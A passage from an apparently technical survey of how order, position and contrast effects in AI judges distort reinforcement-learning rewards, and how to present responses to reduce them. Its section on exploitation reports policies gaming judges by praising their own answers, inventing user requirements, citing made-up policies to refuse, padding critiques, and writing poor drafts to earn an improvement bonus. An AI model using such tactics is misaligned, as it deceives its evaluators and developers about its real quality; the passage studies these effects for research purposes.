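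A second way is to reward a response for beating a baseline. In the common version that Wang and colleagues describe, the policy writes a reference response by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. The judge then compares the sampled response, labeled Response A, with this reference, and the reward is the probability the judge gives to the answer "A".

A third way is to compare several responses to the same prompt with each other. The reward can be a response's number of wins, or it can come from its place in a ranking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, convert places into rewards with

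r = 1 − 2·pos / (G − 1)

where G is the number of responses and pos runs from 0 for the best to G − 1 for the worst. If the judge ranks the three seasons responses full, short, padded, their rewards are 1, 0 and −1. Four responses get 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, however close or far apart they are in quality.

These rewards often go into *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a training method that samples a group of responses to one prompt and rewards each relative to the others. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, write the *advantage* of response i as

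Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Adding the same amount to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. So if an old score in the judge's prompt makes it take 0.4 points off every response in the group, the advantages stay the same, although the lower scores would matter if responses had to reach a pass mark. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

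### Random order turns a position effect into noise

Suppose a judge sees four equally good responses in random order, always ranks the first one highest, and ranks the other three at random. Each response is equally likely to get any rank, so its expected reward is zero, and the position effect doesn't push the policy in any particular direction.

But within a single group, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as they would be if the responses really differed. A judge that gave all four the same score would have produced advantages of zero, so the position effect causes a full-sized update in a random direction where there should have been none.

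Now suppose the responses differ, and the judge ranks the three later ones correctly. The best response gets a reward of 1 when it appears first, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1/3 otherwise, so its average reward is 1/2 instead of 1. The other averages also halve, to 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2.

With G responses in a group, this judge preserves 1 − 2/G of the signal, because it reverses a pair only when the worse response is first in the group. That is half the signal in a group of four and three quarters in a group of eight. The noise in the update stays the same size, so with half the signal, training needs about four times as many groups to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

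Strong judges are much less extreme. GPT-5.2 hardly favored any slot in Sana and colleagues' study. For pairwise rewards, a better guide to how much signal is lost is the flip rate, the share of pairs where the verdict changes when the order is swapped. If each order is equally likely, each response in a pair that flips wins half the time, so a judge with flip rate f preserves about 1 − f of the signal. Even strong judges were inconsistent on 25% to 44% of pairs in Feng and colleagues' hard test. Because close pairs flip most often, the policy mostly loses information about small differences between responses.

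Preference labels have the same problem. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, score pairs of creative texts in both orders. It gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. If ties were rare, swapping the order must have changed which text scored higher in at least a fifth of the pairs. Randomizing the order spreads these errors evenly, but if a dataset always listed one model's responses first, the reward model could learn to prefer that model's style.

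Scoring each response alone avoids contrast effects and effects of response order, but reordering the options in a rubric can still change which response scores highest.

### A fixed slot can flatten the reward

When a judge compares a sampled response with a baseline, the response may always occupy the same slot, as in the version Wang and colleagues describe. If q is the response's quality relative to the baseline, in log-odds, and b is the bonus for its slot, it wins with probability σ(q + b).

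| Sampled response | Chance of winning, no slot bonus | Chance of winning, slot bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the baseline | 50% | 88% |
| One unit better | 73% | 95% |
| Gain from the improvement | 23 points | 7 points |

With the bonus, the response wins so often that an improvement hardly raises its win rate.

How much this harms training depends on what is used as the reward. If the reward is the probability itself, GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores most of the lost scale. For example, three responses with qualities of −1, 0 and 1 have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 without the bonus, and −1.34, 0.28 and 1.06 with it. The policy still learns which response is best, but the gap in advantage between the best two shrinks from 1.22 to 0.78. Training then puts more weight on avoiding bad responses and less on improving good ones.

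A reward that records only a win or a loss is affected more. If one response is as good as the baseline and another is one unit better, one wins and the other loses in 50% of cases without the bonus. With the bonus, this happens in only 16%, because both usually win. When the verdicts differ, the better response wins 73% of the time with or without the bonus. The bonus therefore removes about two thirds of the informative comparisons without making the rest less reliable.

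The second case may be more realistic for judges that reason before they answer. Wang and colleagues report that these judges' probabilities often collapse, presumably towards 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already determined the verdict by the time the judge writes the letter.

A bonus of 2 is also larger than the average position bias of many recent judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the second slot in 65% of the unlabeled advertisement pairs described earlier, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.6 if the versions were otherwise even. A sampled response that always occupied this slot would gain 18 points from a one-unit improvement, compared with 23 if there were no bonus.

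### Contrast with the whole group cancels out

Suppose the judge exaggerates each response's distance from the average of the others:

scoreᵢ = qᵢ + c(qᵢ − mean of the others)

With q̄ as the mean quality of the whole group, this is the same as

scoreᵢ = q̄ + [1 + cG/(G − 1)](qᵢ − q̄)

Every response's score moves away from the group mean in the same proportion. If four responses have qualities 8, 6, 3 and 5, and c is 0.5, their scores become 9.67, 6.33, 1.33 and 4.67. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 1.39, 0.28, −1.39 and −0.28 before and after the change.

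Assimilation follows the same formula with a negative c, and it also cancels unless it is strong enough to make all the scores equal or reverse their order.

The cancellation has practical limits. With c at 1, the best response would score 11.33, which a ten-point scale would cap at 10. If the judge gives whole-number scores, assimilation may produce ties. Some variants of GRPO, including one that Yang and colleagues used to train their judge, don't divide by the standard deviation. With those variants, contrast would make the updates in the example two thirds larger. If the developer adds a fixed bonus for correct formatting, contrast in the quality scores makes that bonus count for less.

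### Contrast with the previous response doesn't

The human interviewers in Radbruch and Schiprowski's study reacted mainly to the candidate they had just seen. To imitate this, suppose the judge sees the same four responses in the order 8, 6, 3, 5. It leaves the first score unchanged. It lowers each later score by half the amount the previous response was above the group mean of 5.5, or raises it by half the amount the previous response was below.

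| Quality | Adjustment | Score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 8.00 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| 6 | −1.25 | 4.75 | 0.28 | −0.36 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 2.75 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 5 | +1.25 | 6.25 | −0.28 | 0.42 |

The response of quality 5 is scored higher because it follows the worst one, and it now outscores the response of quality 6, which is scored lower because it follows the best. Standardizing can't correct this, because the adjustments differ between responses. Training would make the better of the two less likely and the worse one more likely.

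After a single swap in the middle of the group, the two columns of advantages in the table still have a correlation of 0.89, because the best and worst responses keep their places. Yang and colleagues say that any such inversion produces "adversarial gradients" that mislead the policy, which is too strong for a swap like this one.

These four responses can be shown in 24 different orders. The judge ranks the middle two correctly in 14 of them, ties them in four and reverses them in six. Across all the orders, each response is equally likely to come right after any of the others, so its average adjustment is a weak contrast with the whole group, which cancels. Randomizing the order therefore turns this effect into noise as well, but the noise averages out only over many groups, because a policy may never produce the same set of responses again.

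If order is related to quality, the error becomes systematic. For example, if a prompt always listed several models' responses in the same order, the judge would repeatedly underrate the model listed after the strongest one.

Li and Ding's three judges were all less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting one, which resembles this case more than the symmetric one. The cause could be contrast or a habit of alternating verdicts, but either way the effect depends on the previous verdict, so it also differs between the members of a group.

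### Ranks discard distances

Converting scores to ranks removes any distortion that preserves the order of the responses. This includes contrast strong enough to push scores to the ends of the scale, provided it creates no ties. However, ranking also turns small errors in the order into large errors in the reward.

Suppose four responses have qualities 8, 6.1, 6 and 3, and the judge adds 0.2 to the third because of its position, which puts it just above the second. If GRPO computes advantages from the scores, the third response's advantage is only 0.06 higher than the second's. The difference grows to 0.89 if GRPO uses ranks, because adjacent ranks are equally far apart however much the responses differ in quality.

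Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, go further and replace GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ones from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. In the example, the difference would be 1.33. They also calculate that this makes the random part of the update larger, by a factor of

4(G + 1) / [3(G − 1)]

in squared size, which is 1.7 for a group of eight.

Their argument for ranks is that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is more trustworthy than the distances between them. The results support using ranks in that setting. On a summarization task, Qwen3-8B trained with ranks had reached the final validation reward of ordinary GRPO by step 100. But the rewards came from a model that scored each response alone, so neither a response's position nor the other responses could affect the order. When an AI judge reads responses side by side, position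 effects change the order of closely matched responses.

### Judging the group together

Yang and colleagues studied machine translation, where a judge that scores each translation alone often gives several of them the top score. Depending on the dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to 28–64% of translations when it saw them alone and 22–40% when it saw the whole group. Joint judging also raised the share of pairs it ordered correctly from 56% to 70% on average, and from 51% to 89% on a set of idioms, slang and specialist terms. Part of this gain comes from breaking ties, which counted as errors whenever the reference ranking had a winner.

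They then trained a small judge to analyse, rank and score up to four translations together, and used it to train a translation policy with GRPO. For comparison, they trained the same policy with a judge that scored translations one at a time. A separate model graded the results out of 100.

| Reward during training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
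| None (before reinforcement learning) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Judge that scores one translation | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Judge that scores the group | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The gaps in the last two columns are very large because the policy trained with separate scores tended to write English whatever the target language, and its judge didn't penalize this. For translation into English, where this failure couldn't occur, joint judging was only 0.9 points better.

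The experiment shows that the benefit of seeing the other responses can far outweigh any harm from context effects. It doesn't measure those effects, because the two judges differ in whether they see the other translations, not in the order they see them.

### Removing verdicts that form cycles

Liu and colleagues try to clean up pairwise verdicts before turning them into rewards. If a judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each has one win, so rewards based on win rates can't separate them. Such cycles occurred in 5.0% of four-response groups with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

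Their method, *topological consensus rewards*, treats each verdict as an arrow from winner to loser. It then builds a ranking that contradicts few arrows:

1. It moves responses that have no losses to the front and those that have no wins to the back.
2. Among the rest, it picks the response with the most wins minus losses, and repeats.
3. It deletes every arrow that runs against the resulting order.
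4. It rewards each response with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

The reasoning is that a wrong verdict tends to contradict several right ones and so appears in more cycles. In simulations with independent random errors, 85% of the deleted verdicts were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts.

Position effects don't always produce cycles, however. Suppose four equally good responses are numbered 1 to 4, the lower number always takes slot A, and slot A always wins. The responses then have three, two, one and no wins. This ranking is consistent, so the method deletes nothing, and the whole position effect remains in the rewards used to train the policy. If a coin toss decided the slots for each pair, the same judge would produce a cycle in 62.5% of groups. Liu and colleagues state that they target random errors, not consistent biases.

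Qwen3-14B was trained with several kinds of reward, five times each, and GPT-4.1 graded the results on Arena-Hard. The untrained model scored 49.1. Training on separate scores gave 48.4, listwise ranks 49.4, win rates 51.6 and the new method 52.9. The new method's advantage over win rates is a modest 1.3 points. In another of the paper's comparisons, win rates with the same model and prompt scored 50.6, which is 1 point lower, so the difference between sets of runs is almost as large as the gain.

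Listwise ranking, the method most exposed to position in the prompt, hardly improved the policy on this benchmark. Position effects could be one reason. Another is that ranking all the responses in a single verdict gives less independent evidence than judging every pair.

### Ranking against stored responses

*RankBuffer* (2026) combines a baseline with a ranking. For each prompt, it keeps a list of earlier responses, initially four, ordered by quality. The judge reads this list from worst to best, then places a new response in it. If several new responses fall between the same two stored ones, the judge ranks them against each other in a second step. The method then converts the complete order into rewards using Liu and colleagues' formula.

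The new response therefore always comes right after the best stored one. If the judge marks a response down for following a strong one, it will place all the new responses too low. But all eight responses in a group follow the same list, so a uniform shift doesn't change their order. It can only crowd them into fewer intervals. The second step then separates them with a listwise comparison, which may have its own order effects.

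The experiments trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards and averaged the results over four benchmarks.

| Reward | Average score | Judge tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores with GRPO | 53.1 | 25 |
| Stored responses, first step only | 54.3 | 74 |
| Stored responses, both steps | 57.3 | 89 |
| Tournament, each match judged in both orders | 57.5 | 155 |
| Every pair judged in one random order | 57.7 | 201 |

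Without the second step, responses in the same interval shared a rank, and the policy scored 2.9 points lower. This is evidence that forced choices between similar responses contain real information as well as position noise. The judge also relied on the texts of the stored responses. When the prompt showed only their labels, the score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark fell from 82.8 to 51.9.

A stored list, like a single baseline, can become too easy to beat. A policy that is two units better than its baseline is on the same flat part of the logistic curve as one with a slot bonus of 2. When *RankBuffer* stopped updating the list after the first pass through the data, the average score fell from 57.3 to 55.0. But freezing lists made from the policy's own early responses raised the score from 55.3 to 56.5, so an outdated list isn't always the main problem.

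The scores have no error margins. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the judge in both training and the benchmarks, so a policy that had learned this judge's preferences would score higher than its quality warrants.

### The loss in the trained model

No published study appears to have measured how much quality a policy loses because of order or contrast effects in its judge. *RankBuffer* comes close by comparing a tournament that used both orders with an all-pairs method that used one, but the two methods also differ in which responses they compare. A direct test would train copies of one policy with the same judge and the same number of judgments, varying only whether the order is fixed, random, or balanced across both positions. It would also need a condition with random errors at the same rate, to show whether order effects do more harm than ordinary noise.

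The nearest measurement comes from *Rank-Then-Act* (2026), which trains agents on control tasks, including a puzzle game. The rewards come from a model that puts shuffled video frames in order of progress. Using one shuffle instead of several made the reward less stable and could slow learning. This fits the prediction that order effects act as noise when the order is random, but frames from a game have a true sequence, which written responses usually lack.

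Other work measures bias in the judge and infers its effect on the policy. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which studies image judges, warns that a judge that is accurate only when the candidates appear in one order supplies a spurious reward. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) describes a method that rewards responses for beating a reference answer. It reports that reward models built from pretrained language models often start out biased toward one position.

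*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the reward model RRM-7B scored 75.8% on one test of instruction following with the responses in one order and 29.6% with every pair reversed. The average is 52.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who tested the model only in the favorable order would expect a useful reward, but a policy trained with it in random order would receive almost pure noise on such pairs.

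## Whether a model in training can exploit the judge's comparisons

The calculations above assume that the policy doesn't learn to exploit the comparison itself. That assumption can fail through *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward without improving in the way its developer intended, for example by writing wrong solutions that convince the judge. Policies do this to pointwise judges too, so the question here is whether they have more opportunities when the judge sees responses side by side.

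Training makes a behavior more common only if that behavior gets more reward than the alternatives. A policy can therefore learn to exploit an effect only if it has some control over the trigger. In the table, "shown" means that a policy learned the behavior in a training run. "Plausible" means that judges have the weakness and the policy controls the trigger, but no training run has confirmed that a policy learns the behavior. "Possible" means that only reasoning suggests the incentive exists.

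| What sways the verdict | Who controls it | Exploitation in training |
|---|---|---|
| The response's slot | The evaluator | Possible, if the slot depends on the response |
| Length, tone or flattery | The policy | Shown for length in a debate, plausible for the others |
| Claims in the response about its own quality or the user's request | The policy | Shown |
| The quality of an earlier draft | The policy, if it wrote the draft | Shown with a rule-based reward, plausible with an AI judge |
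| A decoy | The policy, if it supplies several responses | Possible |

### Control over slots and neighbours

A model in training can't learn to exploit the judge's position bias if the order is random, because the text of a response doesn't affect where it is placed. It also can't do so if its sampled responses always appear in the same position, because they all get the same bonus.

The slot a response gets can accidentally depend on the response itself. Suppose the training software lists responses in the order they finish, so that shorter ones tend to come first. If the shorter of two equally good responses gets the favored slot 80% of the time, and the response in that slot wins 65% of the time, the shorter response wins 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59% of the time. The policy would learn to write shorter responses even if the judge had no preference about length. Shuffling the responses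 removes this incentive.

An evaluator can also control which response each output is compared with. *R2-Write* (2026) trains a writing model by comparing each output with a fixed, high-quality reference, which the policy can't make worse. In a GRPO group, each output is compared with other samples from the same policy. A sample can't change the text of the others, but it can contain statements that change how the judge reads them.

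### Style matters more in pairs

A policy can freely change its style. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether style affects pairwise verdicts more than separate scores. They call it *distracted evaluation* when a feature changes the verdict but doesn't make the response better or worse by the stated criterion. They tested assertiveness, wordiness and flattery, using four open-weight Llama and Qwen models from 2024 as judges. The judges either compared each pair in both orders or scored each response alone from 1 to 7.

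In the first test, the judges compared answers from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, even if they were wrong. The rewritten answer then won in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the preference came from separate scores. The gap appeared for every judge and every style. Pairwise rates ranged from 25.5% to 42.5%, and rates for separate scores from 7% to 12%.

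Some of these changes may have been correct. On MT-Bench, judges assess the general quality of answers, and a stronger model can improve a weaker model's prose by rewriting it. A second test avoids this problem by using 400 prompts that each combine a question with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges had to assess only whether the responses followed these rules, which a program can check.

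When both responses followed every rule, the correct verdict was a tie. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. Pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered one, and they tended to choose the response with the added style. The larger judges were most susceptible to assertiveness, while the smaller ones often favored wordiness.

The judges did notice real differences, so the many ties did not come simply from giving everything the same score. In a third test, one response followed the rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. Judges generally identified the better response in both formats. When the worse response also had an assertive tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, particularly if that response broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

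Tripathi and colleagues then tested whether style could raise a model's place on a leaderboard. They ranked the six models in MT-Bench and rewrote the answers of the bottom three in an assertive tone. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably in the pairwise ranking, whereas the ranking from separate scores changed less. However, the separate scores may have given a worse ranking to begin with, since they placed GPT-4, probably the strongest of the six, in the bottom three.

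The researchers excluded GPT judges because of their strong position effects and inaccessible token probabilities. They also didn't test judges that reason before deciding, which they left to future work. Most importantly, another model added the styles on instruction, so no policy learned to use them. Training could still turn a judge's mild preference into a fixed habit in the trained model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes cases in which a difference of degree in the judge became a rule in the model it trained.

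### Policies trained on pairwise verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. Normally the judge decided whether a single solution was correct. In a preliminary experiment, it compared two solutions and picked the better one, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. The model hacked this reward faster than the single-solution reward, even with the same number of judgments. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge recognize a wrong one.

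Kenton and colleagues explain that the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This matters in pairwise comparisons because both solutions are often right or both wrong. If the policy solves a problem 70% of the time, two independent solutions are both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%. In these 58% of cases, correctness can't determine the winner, so the reward depends on something else. A judge that assesses solutions separately can accept or reject both, giving neither an advantage. Kenton and colleagues' result is weak evidence on its own because they didn't use separate validation problems or analyse the outputs in detail.

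The main experiment gave the policy a second role as a critic, rewarded by the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. This shows that a policy can learn to lower the judge's verdict on a text shown beside its own when its reward depends on doing so. With limits of up to 150 words, however, the judge stayed reliable for longer than it did without a critic, and the policy's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

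The most direct evidence of exploitation comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, rewarding each response for its win rate against the others in its group. They compared two judges based on Qwen3-8B, one that reasoned before giving its verdict and one that didn't. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, provided the verdicts used to train the judges and test the Llama model.

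The policy trained with the judge that didn't reason scored well with that judge but poorly with the stronger one. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well with both, but by deceiving them. In its outputs, it imitated the end of the text, repeatedly praised its own answer, and restated the user's request with extra requirements that it then met. GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard benchmark, tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. The policy scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's much more capable o3 at 86.8%.

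A response can exploit the comparison by inventing requirements, because the judge may mark down a rival for failing to meet them. The self-praise resembles an anchor supplied by the response. But neither is a position, contrast or decoy effect. This kind of deception also doesn't require side-by-side judging. A policy that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained on separate scores learned to refuse requests by citing an invented policy and then to praise its refusal. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, but its judge was also smaller, so the gap can't be attributed to separate scoring alone.

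### Relative rewards without side-by-side judging

Some experiments found less reward hacking with pairwise rewards. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), an image generator trained on separate scores drifted towards an unnatural dark style while its scores kept rising. Training on pairwise preferences avoided this. The explanation is that separate scores within a group become very close, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which turns tiny gaps into large advantages. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) also reports better results with pairwise rewards for driving videos, in a comparison across five scenarios.

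These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, but a pairwise reward combines a relative reward with a judge that sees both responses. *Pref-GRPO* also tested win rates calculated from separate scores, and these improved stability too, so at least part of the benefit comes from the reward being relative. The reward models in both studies assessed images or video, so they may have different weaknesses from judges that read text.

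A reward can be relative without letting one response affect how the judge reads another. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) score a text response (r) and a reference (r_ref) separately, then use σ(r − r_ref) as the reward. This reward can't exceed 1, so a model gains little by raising an already high score. They trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. After adjustment for length, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while a policy trained on the raw scores won only 0.1%. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, a newer method.

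### Why a decoy doesn't pay in an ordinary group

Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiments showed that a weaker candidate can act as a decoy, helping a similar but better one. Ordinary GRPO gives a policy no incentive to produce such decoys for its own responses, because it rewards or penalizes each response in a group separately.

Suppose the judge ranks A, B and a decoy D, which is a weaker version of A, and the rewards for first, second and third place are 1, 0 and −1. D always comes last. If D doesn't affect how the judge ranks the other two, A and B each come first half the time and average a reward of 0.5. If D raises A's chance of coming first to 60%, the average rewards are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and −1 for D. The decoy helps A at B's expense, but training still makes D less likely.

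The group as a whole can't gain either. The places in a group of G responses add up to G(G − 1)/2, so the rank rewards add up to

G − [2 / (G − 1)] × [G(G − 1) / 2] = 0

whatever order the judge chooses. The attraction effect can still influence training without any exploitation. If the policy often produces failed attempts at A's style, those failures may make its good attempts look better than equally good responses in B's style. The policy would then shift towards A's style while producing fewer of the failures that helped it.

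A fixed total removes the reward for weakening oneself but rewards weakening others, since any place a rival loses goes to another response. With separate scores, a response can hurt the others only indirectly. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) points out that an undeserved reward distorts the group average and so changes the other responses' advantages. For example, if four equally good responses each deserve a 6 but one gets an 8 by praising itself, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. With a comparative judge, the same response can also lower the others' scores directly.

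### When several responses share a reward

A decoy can help a party that benefits whichever of its responses wins. That could be the case if a trainer rewards a whole set of samples when the judge picks any of them, or if a developer enters several models in the same comparison. Valkanova and Yordanov note that decoys can also arise by accident in hiring, when a database holds an applicant's old CV alongside a new one. They add that deliberate decoys would enlarge the pool and lower its average quality.

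Even then, entering a decoy has to work better than the policy's other options. Suppose a policy can enter two responses against one rival response, and its main response is as good as the rival.

| The policy's second response | Chance that one of its responses wins |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A near-copy that the judge treats as the same option | 50% |
| A decoy that helps the main response by 10 points | 60% |
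| A different response that is equally good | 67% |

A second good response is better for the policy than this decoy, because the policy then has two of three equal chances to win. To do better, the decoy would have to raise the main response's chance of winning by more than 17 percentage points. Decoys helped some products by more than that in Itzhak and colleagues' experiments, so an effect this large is possible in a simple choice, but no study has found one with complete responses.

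The policy also has to coordinate its responses. If it samples them separately, it can't tell while writing one whether the other will be strong or weak. It can only write weak responses a fraction q of the time. Suppose two strong responses are near-copies that together win 50% of the time, a strong one with a decoy wins 60%, and two weak ones never win. The policy's chance of winning is then

0.5(1 − q)² + 0.6 × 2q(1 − q)

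This peaks at 51.4%, when one response in seven is weak, so sampling the responses separately reduces the benefit from 10 points to 1.4. A policy that writes both responses in one output could get the full 10 points.

An incentive also has no effect until the policy tries the behavior. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracked 462 answer patterns during training and recorded only 14 cases of exploitation. As a check, the researchers rigged a judge to accept every answer written outside the usual box for final answers. In one run, the policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. In another, it produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw. A useful decoy is probably harder to discover, because a weak response and a suitable strong one have to appear in the same set. No published training run appears to show a policy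 learning to produce decoys.

### Drafts written to be improved

A policy that revises its own work can coordinate the draft and the revision, because it writes both and sees the draft while writing the revision. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart, look at the result and revise the code. In one experiment, the reward was the quality of the revision, scored from 0 to 1, plus 0.1 if the revision scored higher than the draft.

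| Reward | Drafts that ran | Draft quality | Revision quality | Charts improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision only | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| Revision plus bonus | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| Revision plus bonus and half the draft's score | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% |

With the bonus, the policy learned to write very poor drafts and then fix them. Almost every chart improved from draft to final version, but the final charts were hardly better than without the bonus.

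Counting half of the draft's score toward the reward stopped the policy from weakening its drafts. In theory, a small deliberate flaw would still have increased the reward, since lowering the draft's quality by 0.02 lowers the reward by 0.01 and repairing the flaw adds 0.1. The policy didn't learn this and usually repeated its draft instead. Tang and colleagues got better revisions by first giving every sample in a group the same draft and training only the revisions, which removed the incentive to weaken the draft.

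*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) warns of the same exploit in training that rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer. Its researchers had seen the exploit in their own code, but first answers became more accurate in the runs they report. An earlier method, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), starts with a stage that penalizes the policy if its first attempts move away from those of the original model. The penalty was meant to stop the policy from making its two attempts too similar, but it also leaves the policy less room to spoil the first one.

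The bonus for the charts came from fixed rules, which gave a revision the same quality score regardless of the draft. An AI judge that sees both versions could strengthen the incentive to write a poor draft, because the contrast might make the revision look better than it is. Showing the judge only the draft's score could have the opposite effect. In the anchoring experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, low earlier scores usually lowered the next score, so a weak draft would probably lower the revision's score. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy under either arrangement to see which effect is stronger.

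## Ways of presenting responses that reduce the effects

Evaluators often can't change the judge, but they can choose the order of the responses, which ones share a prompt and how many times the judge evaluates them. These choices can cancel several of the effects, though this usually requires extra judge calls.

### Judging each pair in both orders

Averaging a response's graded verdicts over both orders cancels a fixed slot bonus, as the formula for q showed. Comparing every pair of n responses in both orders takes n(n − 1) calls, or 56 for eight responses.

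Averaging over both orders cancels the slot bias exactly only on the scale where the bias is added. Suppose a response is better than its rival by one unit of log-odds, and the slot adds or subtracts two units. The response wins σ(1 + 2) = 95% of the time in the favored slot and σ(1 − 2) = 27% in the other, an average of 61%, compared with 73% without the bias. Averaging win rates therefore gives the right winner but understates its lead. Averaging the log-odds gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the true value, but requires access to the judge's probabilities.

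Swapping the order of whole texts may not be enough when the texts are very long. *PsychePass* (2026), which has judges compare language models acting as therapists, found in pilot tests that swapping left some position bias. So it cuts both dialogues into stages and interleaves them: A's first stage, B's first, B's second, A's second, and so on. Interleaving made the bias negligible, but it only works for texts that divide into matching stages.

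### When the two orders disagree

Many evaluators judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the two verdicts conflict, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does with GPT-5.1 as the judge. This rule keeps the order from determining the winner, but it also discards the judge's weaker preferences. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which tested judges on search results, the rule turned between 24% and more than 45% of pairs into ties. Every judge was more than 85% accurate on the remaining pairs. In about three quarters of the tied pairs, the judge's stated confidence was above 0.95 for both contradictory verdicts, so it didn't reveal the conflict.

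Some of these ties are reasonable. Brocai and Becker argue that even a well-calibrated judge would often be inconsistent on close pairs. Losing those verdicts matters little when an evaluator only wants to find large differences, but it matters much more when all the candidates are close in quality.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's single verdict with a vote of four on 120 comparisons with known answers. The four votes came from two wordings of the prompt, each used with the responses in both orders. If no answer had the most votes, the pair stayed undecided. With Qwen3.6-27B at temperature 1, voting lowered the share of wrong verdicts by 12.8 percentage points but raised the share of undecided pairs by 16.2, so correct verdicts fell by 3.4 points. When a coin toss settled the two-two splits, voting gave 5.4 points more correct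 verdicts than a single call. The toss adds no information about which response is better, but it helps because it is right half the time and an undecided pair never counts as correct.

Leaving pairs undecided is still sensible when mistakes are serious. Feng, Meng and colleagues estimate that, ignoring the three extra calls, it is worthwhile for Qwen if an undecided pair is less than about 0.6 to 0.8 times as bad as an error, depending on the temperature. For Gemma 4 31B, the threshold is about 0.5.

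When the judge's verdict changes with the order, averaging its probabilities can often settle the conflict without a coin flip. Suppose the judge gives the full response from the seasons example a 90% chance of winning in the first slot and 30% in the second. The two verdicts conflict, but the average is 60%, so the full response wins. Feng, Meng and colleagues tested a method of this kind, TrustJudge, on another 120 comparisons with four calls each. Accuracy rose from 67.5% for a single call to 82.6% with Qwen, and from 78.8% to 82.3% with Gemma. The gain comes partly from balancing the order and partly from removing the randomness of a single sampled verdict.

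The same trade-off between accuracy and coverage appears with longer lists. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model picked the same image in every tested order for only 46% of prompts when choosing the best image from a small set. Its advantage over a random choice was 0.123 on those prompts and 0.047 overall. With meaningless codes in place of the letter labels, the model still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected from an unbiased judge.

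### Shuffling and rotating a list

Shuffling the responses is easy, but it only randomizes which one gets the favored position. Averaging over repeated shuffles reduces the advantage, but some responses may still appear first more often than others. If an evaluator shuffles four responses four times, the chance that each appears first exactly once is only 9% (4!/4⁴).

Bito and colleagues tested two ways of using repeated shuffles with their lists of 25 films or books. One combined the rankings from three shuffles by giving each item points for its place in each ranking. This lowered the share of pairs that changed order between runs from 15–21% to 10–14%. The other had the model pick the best item, removed it, reshuffled the rest and repeated. This lowered the share to 8–12% but took 25 calls, which can't run in parallel because each depends on the last. The more stable rankings weren't clearly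 better. With either method, the share of lists with a relevant item in the top five rose or fell by less than 2 percentage points.

*BayesBench* (2026) rotates the answer options, moving them all one place along in each new call, so five calls put each of five options in every position once. Testing every order would take 120 calls. If the position bias is additive, averaging over the rotations cancels it.

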